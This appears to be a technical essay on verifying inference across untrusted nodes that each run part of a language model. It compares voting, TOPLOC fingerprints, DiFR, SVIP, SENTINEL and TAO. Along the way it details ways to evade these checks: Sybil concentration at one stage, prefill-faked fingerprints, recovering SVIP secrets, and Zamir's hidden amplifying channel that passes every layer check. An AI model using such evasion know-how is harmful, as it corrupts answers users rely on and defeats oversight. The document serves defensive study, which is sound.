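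All of these percentages assume that the bad nodes are placed independently and at random. They also assume, as Sarmenta does, that bad nodes return the same wrong result. If they don't, two bad nodes and one honest node at a stage produce three different results, and the client at least knows that something is wrong. The comparison also has to accept honest nodes' results as matching, even though honest nodes with different graphics cards return slightly different numbers. Two colluding nodes can send identical arrays, so a comparison that is too strict will find a match between them and none between the honest nodes.

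### One party with many nodes

Random placement is the assumption that an attacker is most likely to break. Suppose a network has 800 nodes, 100 for each of eight stages, and one party runs 40 of them, the same 5%. If those nodes are spread evenly across the stages, three votes per stage give a 94% chance of a clean result. But if the party puts all 40 at one stage, it controls 40% of that stage, and the chance of a clean result drops to 65%. Without voting it would be 60%, so tripling the work adds five percentage points.

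If the party controls more than half of the nodes in a stage, each additional vote makes it more likely to win. The honest nodes then look faulty, and a network that bans nodes for losing votes will expel them.

Concentrating nodes like this isn't difficult in a system like Petals. Normal nodes load the layers where the network is slowest, but an operator can run modified software that loads whichever layers the operator chooses. Exaggerating the speeds these nodes report to clients also helps. Picking nodes at random would reduce that advantage but slow the service.

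Disjoint chains don't solve the problem, because different nodes can have the same owner. Einstein@Home, which searches for pulsars with volunteers' computers, required matching results from computers owned by at least two different volunteers (*The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery*, 2013). The project used three matching results in its first year and two after that. The rule works only if the project knows who owns each computer, and one party can register many false accounts (Sybil identities).

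### Why comparing the answers as text fails

Different finished answers don't show that a chain is at fault, because language models usually pick each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities they have computed. In the earlier example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Two honest chains that draw independently at this point will pick the same token only about 44% of the time, and from the first difference on they are writing different answers.

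Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that turning the randomness off doesn't fully help, because of the rounding differences described earlier. In the company's test of a model with 235 billion parameters, summarized in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers, all with the same first 102 tokens.

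A better approach is to make everyone use the same random draws. In Petals the client picks the tokens, so it can draw once, send the chosen token down all the chains, and compare the activations that come back. Where a node picks the token, the client can supply a seed, a number that determines all the draws. SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, accepts a separate seed for each request and has a mode that keeps batch size from affecting the output. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for this mode, compared with the 61.5% that Thinking Machines Lab reported for its version. Results may still differ between types of GPU.

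Without a fixed seed, a malicious last node can pick a word to suit its operator even if the model gave that word a probability of 5%, and any one such choice looks like chance.

Checking a finished answer is also much quicker than writing it. The checker already has all the tokens, so it can process them in a single pass, as in prefill. In the 14-machine test of BLOOM, the network generated 0.83 tokens per second but could process a known text of 128 tokens at 32.6 per second. At those speeds, writing 128 tokens takes about two and a half minutes and checking them takes about four seconds. Checking involves roughly the same amount of arithmetic as writing, but most of the waiting is gone. However, the user has to wait for the whole answer before learning whether to trust it.

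### Repeating only some of the work

In *An Efficient Distributed Machine Learning Inference Framework with Byzantine Fault Detection*, Zhou, Mohan and colleagues (2025) describe a scheme from the Information Sciences Institute (ISI) in which the amount of repetition can be adjusted. The model is split over several local devices, any of which may have a Byzantine fault. They add what they call low-cost redundancy and derive how many inferences it takes to detect an attack as a function of the extra computation, with detection taking longer when less is used.

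A simplified calculation (not theirs) illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the system repeats a random 10% of inferences on a trusted device. It catches a node that corrupts every inference after ten inferences on average, and within 29 with 95% probability. It catches a node that corrupts one inference in a hundred after 1,000 on average, ten of them corrupted. Doubling the share of repeated inferences halves these inference counts.

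*On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) uses a similar idea for organizations that hold different data about the same people and compute predictions together. A trusted environment recomputes a random sample of one party's work. If ten of 1,000 predictions have been tampered with, a sample of 100 contains at least one of them about 65% of the time. If 50 have been tampered with, the chance is over 99%. The stated goal is to detect an attack without identifying every bad prediction.

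This kind of checking suits a service that wants to remove bad nodes over time, but it does little to help people who receive corrupted answers before those nodes are removed.

### Who can afford it

Repetition works best for someone who produces results in bulk and can wait to use them. A project that collects training data, like SYNTHETIC-2, could spot-check its nodes and throw out everything from those that fail, before anyone trains on it. This closely resembles the situation Sarmenta analyzed, and about 10% more work would greatly reduce errors, provided that banned operators can't easily come back.

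Repeating the work is expensive for someone chatting with a large model. With three votes per stage, a single conversation with BLOOM needs 66 small GPUs instead of 22. If the network charges money, tripling the work makes sense only when a stranger's GPU costs less than a third of what a trustworthy provider would charge for the same job. A short, important question might be an exception, because the user would happily pay three or five times a very small amount.

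Repeating the work and voting on the answer makes wrong results less likely, but it also makes prompts less private. If 5% of nodes are bad, the chance that at least one bad node sees some form of the prompt is 34% with eight nodes and 71% with 24.

Repeating the work also adds network traffic. Each activation is small during decoding, but in a model as wide as GPT-3, a 2,000-token prompt produces about 47 mebibytes of activations at every boundary between stages. Sending one copy to a checker over a 100-megabit-per-second home connection takes about four seconds, and voting requires three copies per stage. Sending a short fingerprint instead would remove most of this delay, but another machine would still have to repeat the computation.

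## Fingerprints of activations: locality-sensitive hashing and its relatives

A fingerprint is a short summary of an activation. A node sends the fingerprint with its results, and the checker repeats the computation and compares its own activation with the summary, so the node doesn't have to send the activation itself. Designing a summary that matches across honest machines is hard because they round differently.

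### Why an ordinary hash doesn't work

Programmers usually summarize data with a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Such a hash works well for data that should be identical everywhere. In the decentralized training run that Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) describe in *INTELLECT-2*, each node computed the SHA-256 hash of the model parameters it downloaded and discarded them if the hash was wrong.

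Two honest machines running the same model on the same input almost never produce identical activations. If the activations differ in even the last bit of one number, their cryptographic hashes look as unrelated as those of activations from two different models. The checker therefore can't use a hash mismatch to distinguish a corrupted result from an honest one.

Rounding the numbers more coarsely before hashing them doesn't solve the problem. If one machine computes a number as 2.499 and the other computes it as 2.501, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 on the first and 3 on the second. Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, has 4,096 numbers per token in its activations. If each has only a 1% chance of rounding differently on the two machines, the chance that all of them match is roughly one in a billion billion.

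Exact hashes are still useful when a check allows a tolerance. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a design for auditing companies that train and run models for others, uses both. A hash shows that nobody has changed the recorded data. The checker then compares its recomputed numbers with the recorded ones, allowing a difference that depends on the number format.

A *locality-sensitive hash* gives similar summaries for similar inputs, so the checker can measure how far apart two results are and decide whether rounding could explain the distance.

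### TOPLOC, step by step

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, present a scheme of this kind, which their company, Prime Intellect, has used in two large public runs. It works on the activations of the last layer, from which the model computes the probabilities of the next token. The node makes one fingerprint for every 32 tokens it generates:

1. It collects the last-layer activations for the 32 tokens. For Llama 3.1-8B these are 131,072 numbers.
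2. It picks the 128 largest, ignoring their signs, and notes their positions.
3. It looks for a divisor that leaves a different remainder for each of the 128 positions. The positions themselves can be too large to fit into two bytes, but the remainders fit.
4. It computes a polynomial through 128 points. Each point has a remainder as its x-coordinate and the activation value at that position, read as a 16-bit whole number, as its y-coordinate. The node does this in modular arithmetic, so that every coefficient also fits into two bytes.
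5. It sends the divisor and the 128 coefficients, 258 bytes in all.

Sending the activations themselves would take 262 kilobytes, about a thousand times as much. With the polynomial, the node also doesn't have to send the positions, because the checker can work them out.

The checker runs the model on the prompt and the finished answer, and finds its own 128 largest values. For each one, it divides the position by the node's divisor and puts the remainder into the polynomial, which gives the node's claimed value at that position. A BF16 number has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent (the power of two that sets its rough size) and seven for its fraction, or mantissa. The checker counts how many exponents agree and, where they do, calculates the mean and median distance between the mantissas. The node passes if enough exponents match and both the mean and the median are below their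 thresholds.

Here is the procedure with three values instead of 128, and with decimal digits instead of bits. The three largest numbers in an activation are 27 at position 1, 34 at position 8 and 24 at position 12. In scientific notation, 27 is 2.7 × 10¹, so the node writes it as 127, which is the exponent 1 followed by the digits 27. The other two become 134 and 124.

The node now needs a divisor. Seven won't do, because positions 1 and 8 both leave a remainder of 1. Six works, with remainders 1, 2 and 0. The polynomial has to pass through the points (1, 127), (2, 134) and (0, 124), and the only one of its degree that does is

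2x² + x + 124.

The node sends the numbers 6, 2, 1 and 124.

The checker's GPU rounds a little differently and gets 27, 33 and 24 at the same positions. The polynomial gives 127, 134 and 124. All three exponents match, and the digits differ by 0, 1 and 0. The mean difference is one third and the median is zero, so the node passes with a threshold of, say, 2.

Suppose instead that the node ran a model that needs less compute, and that the right model has its largest values at positions 3, 5 and 8, where they are 31, 29 and 38. At those positions the polynomial gives 145, 179 and 134. The last two digits are off by 14, 50 and 4, a mean of about 23, so the node fails. In the real scheme most of the exponents would be wrong too, because a polynomial in modular arithmetic takes practically random values at points the node didn't fit it to.

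The documentation for Prime Intellect's *TOPLOC* software includes a small test that uses the top four values and makes every activation 1% larger before the check. All the exponents still match, and the mantissas are off by one to two units on average. Whether a change of that size passes depends entirely on the thresholds the checker's operator sets.

### Why the largest values, and why checking is cheap

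Rounding errors do the most damage to small numbers. Each number in an activation is a sum of many positive and negative terms. Around 100, neighboring BF16 numbers are 0.5 apart. If such an error gets into a sum that ends up at 150, it changes the result by a third of a percent. If the positive and negative terms nearly cancel and the result is 0.3, the same error is bigger than the result and can even flip its sign. (GPUs usually keep running sums in a more precise format, which makes the errors smaller but still leaves the small results worst off.)

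Two honest machines will therefore mostly agree on which values are largest and roughly how large they are. They may differ on which value ranks 128th, but this causes a mismatch at only one point in the comparison, and the thresholds allow for a few mismatches.

The fingerprint leaves out the other 99.9% of the numbers. An error from an early stage usually spreads to the largest values by the last layer, but a change that somebody confines to the smaller values of the fingerprinted activation can go unnoticed.

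Checking is faster than generating because one prefill pass replaces all the decoding steps. During decoding, a GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory again for every new token, and it spends much of its time waiting for them. During the check, it reads them once for the whole text. The time saved depends on how efficiently the original node was working. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, put the speed advantage of prefill at three to five times in practice, while Prime Intellect advertises checks up to 100 times faster than the original inference. Checking saves less time if the text came from a busy server, because the server decodes for many users at once and shares each reading of the parameters among them. It saves more if the text came from a chain of home computers, which also has to wait for the network at every token.

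The node has little extra to do. In the INTELLECT-2 run, making the fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%.

### What TOPLOC has and hasn't caught

In their trials, Ong and colleagues swapped the model, altered the prompt and changed the numerical precision. They also varied conditions that differ among honest operators, such as GPU type and the order of the arithmetic. TOPLOC detected every unauthorized change and flagged no honest machine.

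TOPLOC's perfect score on these tests doesn't show how well it detects smaller changes, and later papers disagree about that. Jaghouar and colleagues write that TOPLOC reliably detects compressed models. Karvonen and colleagues object that its single set of thresholds for all models is too coarse to detect minor deviations such as compression. When they trained a separate classifier for each setting, the same kind of fingerprint revealed even 8-bit storage of keys and values. The fingerprint evidently contains the information, but a threshold loose enough for every model and GPU discards some of it.

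A more serious gap is that a valid fingerprint doesn't prove that the large model wrote the text. An operator can let a small model write the answer, run the large model over the finished text once, and send a valid fingerprint of that pass. This saves a lazy operator most of the work, because the large model does one prefill instead of hundreds of decoding steps. A malicious operator with the whole model can use the same trick to return any text, including text that no model wrote. Karvonen and colleagues therefore call fingerprints of this kind a proof of "reconstructability" and not of authentic generation.

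Jaghouar and colleagues added separate checks for this in INTELLECT-2, where each node had a complete 32-billion-parameter model. A trusted validator examines the probabilities that the large model assigns to the tokens in an answer. If the large model generated the answer, most of the probabilities are close to 1. If a smaller model did, a second cluster appears near 0. The validator also rejects answers that end on a stop token with a probability below 10%, since stopping early saves work, and checks that the node worked on its assigned problems instead of picking easy ones. These checks suit operators who try to save work throughout an answer, but replacing a single word in a long answer doesn't produce a second cluster.

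Ong and colleagues also point out that a dishonest customer could search for prompts on which the arithmetic is unusually unstable, so that honest work fails the check. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), who propose a cryptographic alternative in *TensorCommitments*, object that the checker needs the model's parameters and a GPU with enough memory to run the model, and that the fingerprint exposes part of the model's internal state. The checker also sees the prompt and the answer, as in any replay of a real request.

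Checking requires a GPU, so users who joined the network because the model doesn't fit on their own machines can't check anything themselves and have to trust someone who can.

### TOPLOC v2 and the SYNTHETIC-2 run

The original TOPLOC was made for nodes that hold a complete model. Prime Intellect built a second version for SYNTHETIC-2, in which a node could hold just one stage. The checker first tests the result at the end of the chain. If it is correct, the whole group of nodes gets its reward. If it isn't, the checker replays the stages in order to find the first node whose proof doesn't match. It then rejects the answer and takes away that node's reward, a penalty known as *slashing*.

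Stopping at the first mismatch spares the honest nodes further down the chain, which have only passed the error on.

This only works if each node fingerprints the activation it actually sends. A node could give the checker a fingerprint of the correct activation but send its neighbor something else. The neighbor would then be the first with a mismatch and would be blamed. An ordinary hash can fix this because the receiver has the same array the sender sent and doesn't need to recompute it. If the sender signs a hash of what it sends, the receiver can later prove what arrived. Prime Intellect's posts about the run don't mention a step like this.

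Version 2 also checks how the node picked each token. The node takes the model's score for each candidate token, adds a random number to it and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers are of a kind called Gumbel noise, this picks each token with exactly the probability that the model gave it. A checker that can reproduce the noise can work out which token the node should have picked, and so can detect text from another source.

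Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (July 2025) reports that the network attracted 1,253 GPUs and produced four million samples. The median check used one twenty-fifth of the resources of the original inference. Prime Intellect penalized nodes 37 times and counts all 37 penalties as false positives, meaning the nodes were honest. This gives an error rate of 0.000925% of samples.

That is a very low rate, and good evidence that the tolerance was wide enough for the hardware in the run. The operators may have seen it differently, because at least 6% of the nodes lost a reward unfairly if each penalty hit a different node. Of the GPUs, 736 were in 92 eight-GPU nodes, so the network had at most 609 nodes.

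Prime Intellect did not report how much cheating the checks missed. If all 37 penalties hit honest nodes, the system penalized no cheaters in four million samples. In that case, either nobody cheated or the checks missed everyone who did, and the published figures are consistent with both.

To measure how often a checker misses cheating, someone has to plant wrong results and count how many it finds. A few hundred can be enough. If the checker finds all of 300 planted errors, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of errors of that type. The result would not carry over to subtler errors, so the choice of planted errors matters more than their number.

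### Other ways to recognize honest work

Three other designs differ from TOPLOC in what the node sends and in who must be trusted. DiFR, by Karvonen and colleagues, has one version for tokens and another for activations. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the user a secret test for recognizing a model. *SENTINEL* checks for unusual activations during training.

| Design | What the node sends for checking | Who needs to be trusted | What the design can catch |
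|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | A checker with the model and the full text | Wrong model, prompt or precision |
| Token-DiFR | Nothing except the answer | A checker with the model and the full text | Compressed models, wrong choice of tokens |
| Activation-DiFR | A few numbers for some or all tokens | A checker with the model and the full text | Compressed models, after very few tokens |
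| SVIP | About 4 kilobytes per prompt | The platform that trains the test and issues secrets | A smaller model in place of the right one |
| SENTINEL | Its normal output, routed through a verifier | Verifiers between all stages, honest nodes during warm-up | Activations or gradients unlike the recent average |

### Shared random numbers and random projections

Token-DiFR turns the random choice of tokens into evidence. The user or checker supplies the seed, so both sides add the same noise to the model's scores. Suppose the model scores "know" at 5.0 and "have" at 4.9, and the noise adds 0.3 and 0.8. "Have" wins by 5.7 to 5.3. If the provider returns "have", its penalty score is zero. If it returns "know", the score is 0.4, a gap that rounding might conceivably explain. A word with a total of 1.2 would score 4.5. In general, the score is

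(ℓ[v] + T·g[v]) − (ℓ[c] + T·g[c]),

where *v* is the token that the checker would have picked, *c* is the token that the provider returned, ℓ is the model's score for a token, g is the noise and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness there is.

With honest providers, more than 98% of tokens match exactly, and where they don't, usually only two or three alternatives are plausible. This leaves an operator much less freedom than a check of whether the text looks statistically normal. Karvonen and colleagues showed this with a provider that compresses the model and then adjusts the temperature until its answers look as probable, on average, as the real model's. A detector based on average probability almost completely failed to detect this, but Token-DiFR still detected it.

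The tests covered three models with up to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each of nine configurations per model. Token-DiFR detected compression to 4 bits almost perfectly from 300 tokens, roughly one long answer. Detecting 8-bit storage of keys and values typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, because a slightly degraded model picks the same token as the original over 95% of the time.

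Mixed hardware made detection harder. When the checker had to accept several types of GPU setup as honest, the standard score for the largest of the three models missed both a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 and a simulated bug that chose at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. Hugging Face's widely used program for running models differed from the reference by about as much as 8-bit storage did, even though it was working correctly. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the main comparison and say that users must decide whether to accept such a difference.

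The missed bug is the result most relevant to sabotage, since a malicious operator may want to change only a few words, and averaging the score over thousands of tokens hides them. Karvonen and colleagues found that giving more weight to rare, large gaps restored good detection of the bug. In a split model, though, the checker can learn from a suspicious token only that something went wrong, and must replay the stages to find the node. The researchers also haven't tested the method with speculative decoding, which guesses several tokens ahead and gives Shard most of its speed.

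Anyone with a suitable GPU can already use Token-DiFR on providers of open models by asking for answers at temperature zero, where there is no sampling noise to share. These tests would reveal many honest mistakes, which do happen. In tests of providers serving the open model Kimi K2, some providers' tool use was only 61 to 72% similar to the reference. A dishonest provider, however, can behave well at temperature zero and cheat at every other setting. The version of *DiFR* presented at the ICML conference in 2026 emphasizes that, with shared seeds, a checker can also verify any logged request after the fact.

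Activation-DiFR doesn't require the node and the checker to share a sampling seed. Instead, they share a seed for generating a random matrix, and each multiplies its activation by that matrix. This reduces thousands of numbers to, say, eight or 32. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that random projections like this roughly preserve the distances between vectors, so the checker can compare the activations by measuring the distance between the two short vectors.

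This was enough to detect 4-bit compression from two tokens, and it took less data than TOPLOC. In the hardest test, where the provider and checker used different types of GPU, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token to detect 8-bit storage of keys and values almost perfectly, while TOPLOC needed 32. On matching GPUs, both needed less than one byte. But like TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR can't establish who chose the tokens, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining it with Token-DiFR for critical uses.

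### A secret test for the right model

SVIP is designed for users who can't run the model themselves. A platform that connects users with providers does the heavy computation in advance by training two small networks. The first turns the model's last-layer activations for a prompt into a short vector, and the second predicts a label from that vector. The user can compute the correct label directly from the prompt. The networks are trained on the activations of one particular model, so if a provider uses a different model, the predicted label will be wrong.

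The simplest form of this scheme is easy to defeat. A provider who can also compute the label can search for a vector that produces it, without running any language model. In a test by Sun and colleagues, this attack worked 99.9% of the time. In the full version, the label therefore also depends on a secret that the platform gives only to the user. The provider gets a scrambled form of the secret, which it needs to compute the vector but which doesn't reveal the label.

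Sun and colleagues tested five models with 13 to 70 billion parameters against six smaller substitutes. The test wrongly flagged an honest provider on 3.0 to 4.4% of prompts and let a substitute pass on less than 3%. (They call wrongful accusations "false negatives", the reverse of Prime Intellect's usage.) They also trained a classifier to recognize the model from the text alone. It flagged 36% of honest answers and let 59% of substitutes through, so a user can learn little about which model was used from reading the answer.

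The user can run the check in less than a hundredth of a second, using about 1.4 gigabytes of GPU memory. If both error rates are below 5% for a single prompt, checking 30 independent prompts brings each below one in 100,000.

This calculation assumes that the provider always cheats. Suppose instead that a provider substitutes the model on one prompt in a hundred, and the test flags 3.5% of honest answers and passes 2% of substitutes. The share of prompts that pass falls from 96.5% to about 95.6%, and it would take thousands of prompts to distinguish that drop from chance.

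The platform also has to replace each secret after 400 to 600 prompts, because an attacker with several hundred prompts under one secret can train a small adapter that makes a cheaper model's activations look right. An attacker who poses as a user can also collect pairs of secrets and their scrambled forms and learn to undo the scrambling. After 200,000 pairs, this attack recovered 12 to 40% of new secrets, depending on the model. Sun and colleagues count SVIP as secure until an attack works half the time, though someone protecting anything important would probably want a stricter limit. By their standard, they estimate that SVIP can handle 80 to 120 million prompts before the platform has to retrain the networks, which takes under an hour and a half on one GPU.

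A more basic weakness of SVIP is that the vector depends on the prompt and not on the answer, so a malicious operator can run the right model on the prompt, send a valid vector and return different text. SVIP tests whether the provider ran the right model, which is the main question with a lazy operator. It was not built to find small, deliberate errors in the output.

### Running averages between the stages

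SENTINEL does without any replay. Its verifiers sit between the stages, and all traffic passes through them. Each keeps a running average of the activations from its stage, updated at every training step:

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × mean of the latest activations.

When a node submits an activation, the verifier compares it with this average in four ways, including the typical size of the differences and the share of numbers with the opposite sign. It checks gradients, the signals that travel backward through the chain during training, in a similar way. The verifier sets its thresholds from the spread of recent normal values. An extreme outlier gets a node banned at once. Milder outliers count as violations, and five violations lead to a ban. After 100 clean steps, the verifier removes one violation from the node's count. These checks take little enough computation to run on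 CPUs alone.

When a verifier flags a node, it also notifies the verifiers further down the chain. They then attribute anomalies in the same batch to the upstream error, so that honest nodes are not blamed for errors they inherited.

In the main experiments, 128 nodes trained a model with 600 million parameters. The nodes were split into 16 stages of eight, with two malicious nodes in each stage. SENTINEL banned all the nodes that sent zeros or random numbers as activations, on average within about seven steps. Without SENTINEL, an attack with zeros raised the final loss (a measure of prediction error) from 3.8 to 11.8. With it, the loss stayed at 3.8.

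SENTINEL missed some subtler attacks, but they did little damage. It caught none of the nodes that flipped the signs of some of their gradients, and the loss was at most 3.99. In a larger model with three malicious nodes out of eight per stage, it also missed every node that added noise to its activations, and the loss barely rose. *SENTINEL* includes a proof that attacks below the threshold can change the result of training only by a limited amount, provided fewer than half the nodes at each stage are malicious.

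Strict thresholds also flag honest nodes. When malicious nodes in the larger model sent activations from 100 steps earlier, SENTINEL caught every malicious node, but more than six in ten of the nodes it flagged were honest. False positives also increased when more than about 60% of the malicious nodes coordinated their attacks.

The claim that missed attacks do little harm depends on measuring harm by average loss, but a model with a backdoor like Gensyn's can still have a normal average loss.

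Using running averages to check a model in service would be harder still. SENTINEL needs a warm-up of about 1,000 steps with only honest nodes, which an open network can't easily arrange. It also works best when deviations are large or persistent, because training takes thousands of steps and can absorb a few bad ones. But a user who asks about a medicine gets only one answer. Activations differ greatly between a question about medicine and a request for a poem, so the normal range has to be wide, and an activation that leads to the wrong dose can fall well within it. To find that error, a checker has to run the model to get the right activation for that prompt.

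## Why correct-looking stages can still give a wrong answer

The final answer can be wrong even when every stage looks correct. Fingerprints and replays both accept small differences. The usual argument for trusting them is that if a checker finds every stage's result correct to within a thousandth, which is about how much honest machines differ, the final answer must be about right too.

The final output can be wrong even when every layer passes its check, because a layer can enlarge any error in the input it receives. *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* (Zamir, 2026) proves that for any network of a simple standard type, there is another network that gives exactly the same answers, but in which an attacker can move the output anywhere within its normal range while every layer passes its check.

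### A channel that carries nothing

The networks in the proof have *k* layers. Layer *i* multiplies its input by a table of weights, A[i], and then replaces all negative numbers with zero, a step called ReLU. (The last layer skips ReLU.) Whoever runs the network gives the checker a list of claimed results, y[0], y[1] and so on up to y[k]. The list is *layerwise consistent* with tolerance δ if y[0] is the real input and, for every layer, each number in y[i] differs by at most δ from the corresponding number in

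ReLU(A[i] · y[i−1]).

The checker computes the expected list of values for a layer from the claimed result of the previous layer, which may itself be wrong. If the tolerance δ is zero, only the correct list passes. If δ is larger, many lists pass, and the attacker can choose among them.

Zamir takes an arbitrary network and appends extra numbers to each layer's result, two for every output of the network. One is for raising the output and the other for lowering it, and they have to be separate because ReLU removes negative numbers. The first layer sets the extra numbers to zero. Each layer after that multiplies them by a constant *g*, and the last layer multiplies them by a weight *M* and adds them to the outputs or subtracts them. In an honest run they stay at zero, so the new network gives the same answers as the original for every input. Rounding can't make them nonzero, because zero times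 *g* is exactly zero on every GPU.

The last weight has to be

M = 2R / (δ · g^(k−2)),

where *R* is the largest size an output can have. Zamir's example uses an output scale of 20, which is realistic for the scores a language model gives to candidate tokens, a tolerance of 0.001, an amplification of 2 and a depth of 20 layers. Then *M* is 40 / (0.001 × 2^18), or about 0.15, a perfectly ordinary weight.

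Suppose the correct score for some token is 5 and the attacker wants it to be 15. The attacker reports 0.00025 instead of 0 in a suitable channel after the first layer, then computes everything else exactly as required.

| After layer | Value in the channel | Deviation found by the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| 2 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.128 | 0 |
| 15 | 4.1 | 0 |
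| 19 | 65.5 | 0 |
| 20 | adds 10 to the score | 0 |

The only deviation in the run is a quarter of the 0.001 that the checker allows. In a chain of nodes, only the node with the first layer would have to be dishonest, because the honest nodes after it would amplify the error through their normal computation. The effect depends heavily on where the error is introduced. With the same weights, a node that injected the full 0.001 after layer 10 could move the score by only 0.08.

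The theorem concerns a network built deliberately to contain such a channel. It doesn't show that the models people download contain one, and it covers only plain layered networks, without the attention and normalization steps of a language model. Zamir answers the objection that the network was purpose-built by noting that the attacker may supply the network. Audits today mostly consist of running benchmarks, which can't distinguish between two networks that always give the same answers.

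In decentralized serving, this risk is greater where anyone can upload a customized version of a model and have strangers serve it. If a network serves a well-known open model, the operators don't design it, and a hash of the parameters reveals any change.

Shi and colleagues found in November 2026 that, in ordinary models, deviations no larger than those caused by hardware differences between honest machines could ruin answers. The four checkers they tested, including TOPLOC, mostly failed to identify the source of the deviations.

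### Catching the error and blaming the right node

Detection and attribution can fail separately. If detection fails, the checker accepts the corrupted result and the user gets a bad answer. If only attribution fails, the checker rejects the result but identifies the wrong node as the culprit, or none. The user knows to try again, but the malicious node stays in the network, and an honest operator may lose a reward or be removed.

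An error that grows on its way down the chain is an easy way to get the wrong name. Suppose a checker runs the whole model itself, starting from the prompt, and compares each node's activation with its own. It accepts differences of up to 1%. Node 2 alters its result by slightly less than that, and the honest nodes after it amplify the change. The percentages here are invented:

| Node | Difference from the checker's own run | Difference when replayed on the input it received |
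|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 (malicious) | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 4% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 9% | 0.2% |

If a checker attributes the fault to the first node above 1%, it will identify node 3, whose operator did nothing wrong. Checking only the end of the chain will detect the 9% but not which node is responsible.

A checker can instead replay each stage on the input it actually received, as in the right-hand column, which clears node 3. This requires a trustworthy record of what each node received, such as a signed hash. During decoding, the checker also needs the node's earlier inputs from that conversation, which the client in Petals already keeps. The checker needs only enough memory for one stage at a time, so people who could never run the whole model can still do this kind of replay.

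But no operator in the right-hand column is above 1%, so the false accusation is gone but no correct one replaces it. Replaying each stage on the input it received is the same check as in Zamir's definition, so the theorem applies to it directly. The check protects honest operators from blame for other people's errors, but it doesn't guarantee the user a correct answer.

A careful network would therefore use both columns. It would compare the answer with a clean run to decide whether the answer is usable, and use the replays to decide whether anyone deserves a penalty. If the answer is wrong but every stage looks fine, the network can discard the answer and record which nodes took part.

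Such records quickly become informative if clients choose their chains at random. Suppose there are eight stages with 100 nodes for each. The malicious node is in every chain it ruins, while the chance that any of the seven honest nodes in the first ruined chain is also in the second is about 7%. The records help only against an attacker who corrupts results repeatedly and is noticed each time, and they help less when clients prefer fast nodes, because the same few nodes then keep appearing together.

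### Narrowing the dispute to one operation

Another defense is to make the tolerance smaller, which leaves an attacker less room. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) does this by setting a separate limit for each operator (a single step, such as one matrix multiplication). The models tested have between 1,000 and 5,000 operators.

One of TAO's two kinds of limit is theoretical and follows from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. If a machine adds *n* numbers in 32-bit precision, the error is at most about (n−1) · 2^−24 times the sum of their absolute values. For 4,096 numbers, the factor (n−1) · 2^−24 is 0.00024. Because real rounding errors partly cancel, TAO normally uses a version that treats them as random. This version replaces n−1 with 4√(n−1), which lowers the factor to 0.000015.

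The other limit comes from measurement. Yao and colleagues ran each model on four types of Nvidia GPU, recorded how much each operator's results differed, and tripled the largest differences as a safety margin. For language models, the measured errors were still 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

A dispute goes as follows:

1. The provider runs the model, returns the answer and publishes hashes of the model, the input and the output. The answer becomes final unless somebody objects within a set time.
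2. A challenger runs the same request. If the results differ by more than the measured limits, the challenger can open a dispute.
3. The provider divides the computation into parts and publishes hashes of what went into each part and what came out.
4. The challenger picks the first part whose output is outside the limits, and thereby accepts everything before it, including that part's input.
5. The two repeat this until they have narrowed the dispute to one operator.
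6. If the provider's result for that operator is outside the theoretical limit, the provider loses. If it is inside, a small committee runs the operator again and votes using the measured limit.

Because both sides have accepted the input, the provider is responsible only for how the operator processed it. In a chain, the same procedure could stop at the boundary between two nodes, though Yao and colleagues designed it for a single provider running the whole model.

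The provider's extra work is small. The settings that TAO requires added 0.3% to the running time of Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. A dispute over this model took 13 rounds when the provider split the computation in two each round, and the challenger did the equivalent of between 0.46 and 1 full pass through the model. Across all four models tested, the range was 0.39 to 1.24 passes. When the provider split the computation into twelve or more parts each round, a dispute over a smaller model took about three rounds. These figures leave out the main burden, because somebody with comparable hardware must rerun the request before a dispute can start.

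Yao and colleagues also attacked their own system. Their attacker knew all the limits, could adjust every operator's result at once, and tried to change the model's prediction without exceeding any limit. With the measured limits, the attack never succeeded on any of three models, even after they loosened the limits threefold. With the theoretical limits alone, it succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B. The measured limits also caused no disputes in 1,000 honest runs. A plot of the differences between honest GPUs against depth showed isolated spikes but no general growth.

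This is good evidence that an ordinary model need not behave like Zamir's, but it has a narrow base. The tests used 32-bit arithmetic, while most networks serve models in BF16, where rounding is about 65,000 times coarser. Honest machines then differ by more, the limits have to be wider, and the attacker has more room. On the language model, the attack also aimed at a single next token, not at a whole answer. That small errors don't add up is an observation about three models, and it offers no protection against a model that somebody built to make them add up. (Zamir's channel as described would fail TAO's theoretical limit if a dispute got that far, because every term in the sum is zero and so the permitted error is zero. That is a lucky feature of a simple construction.)

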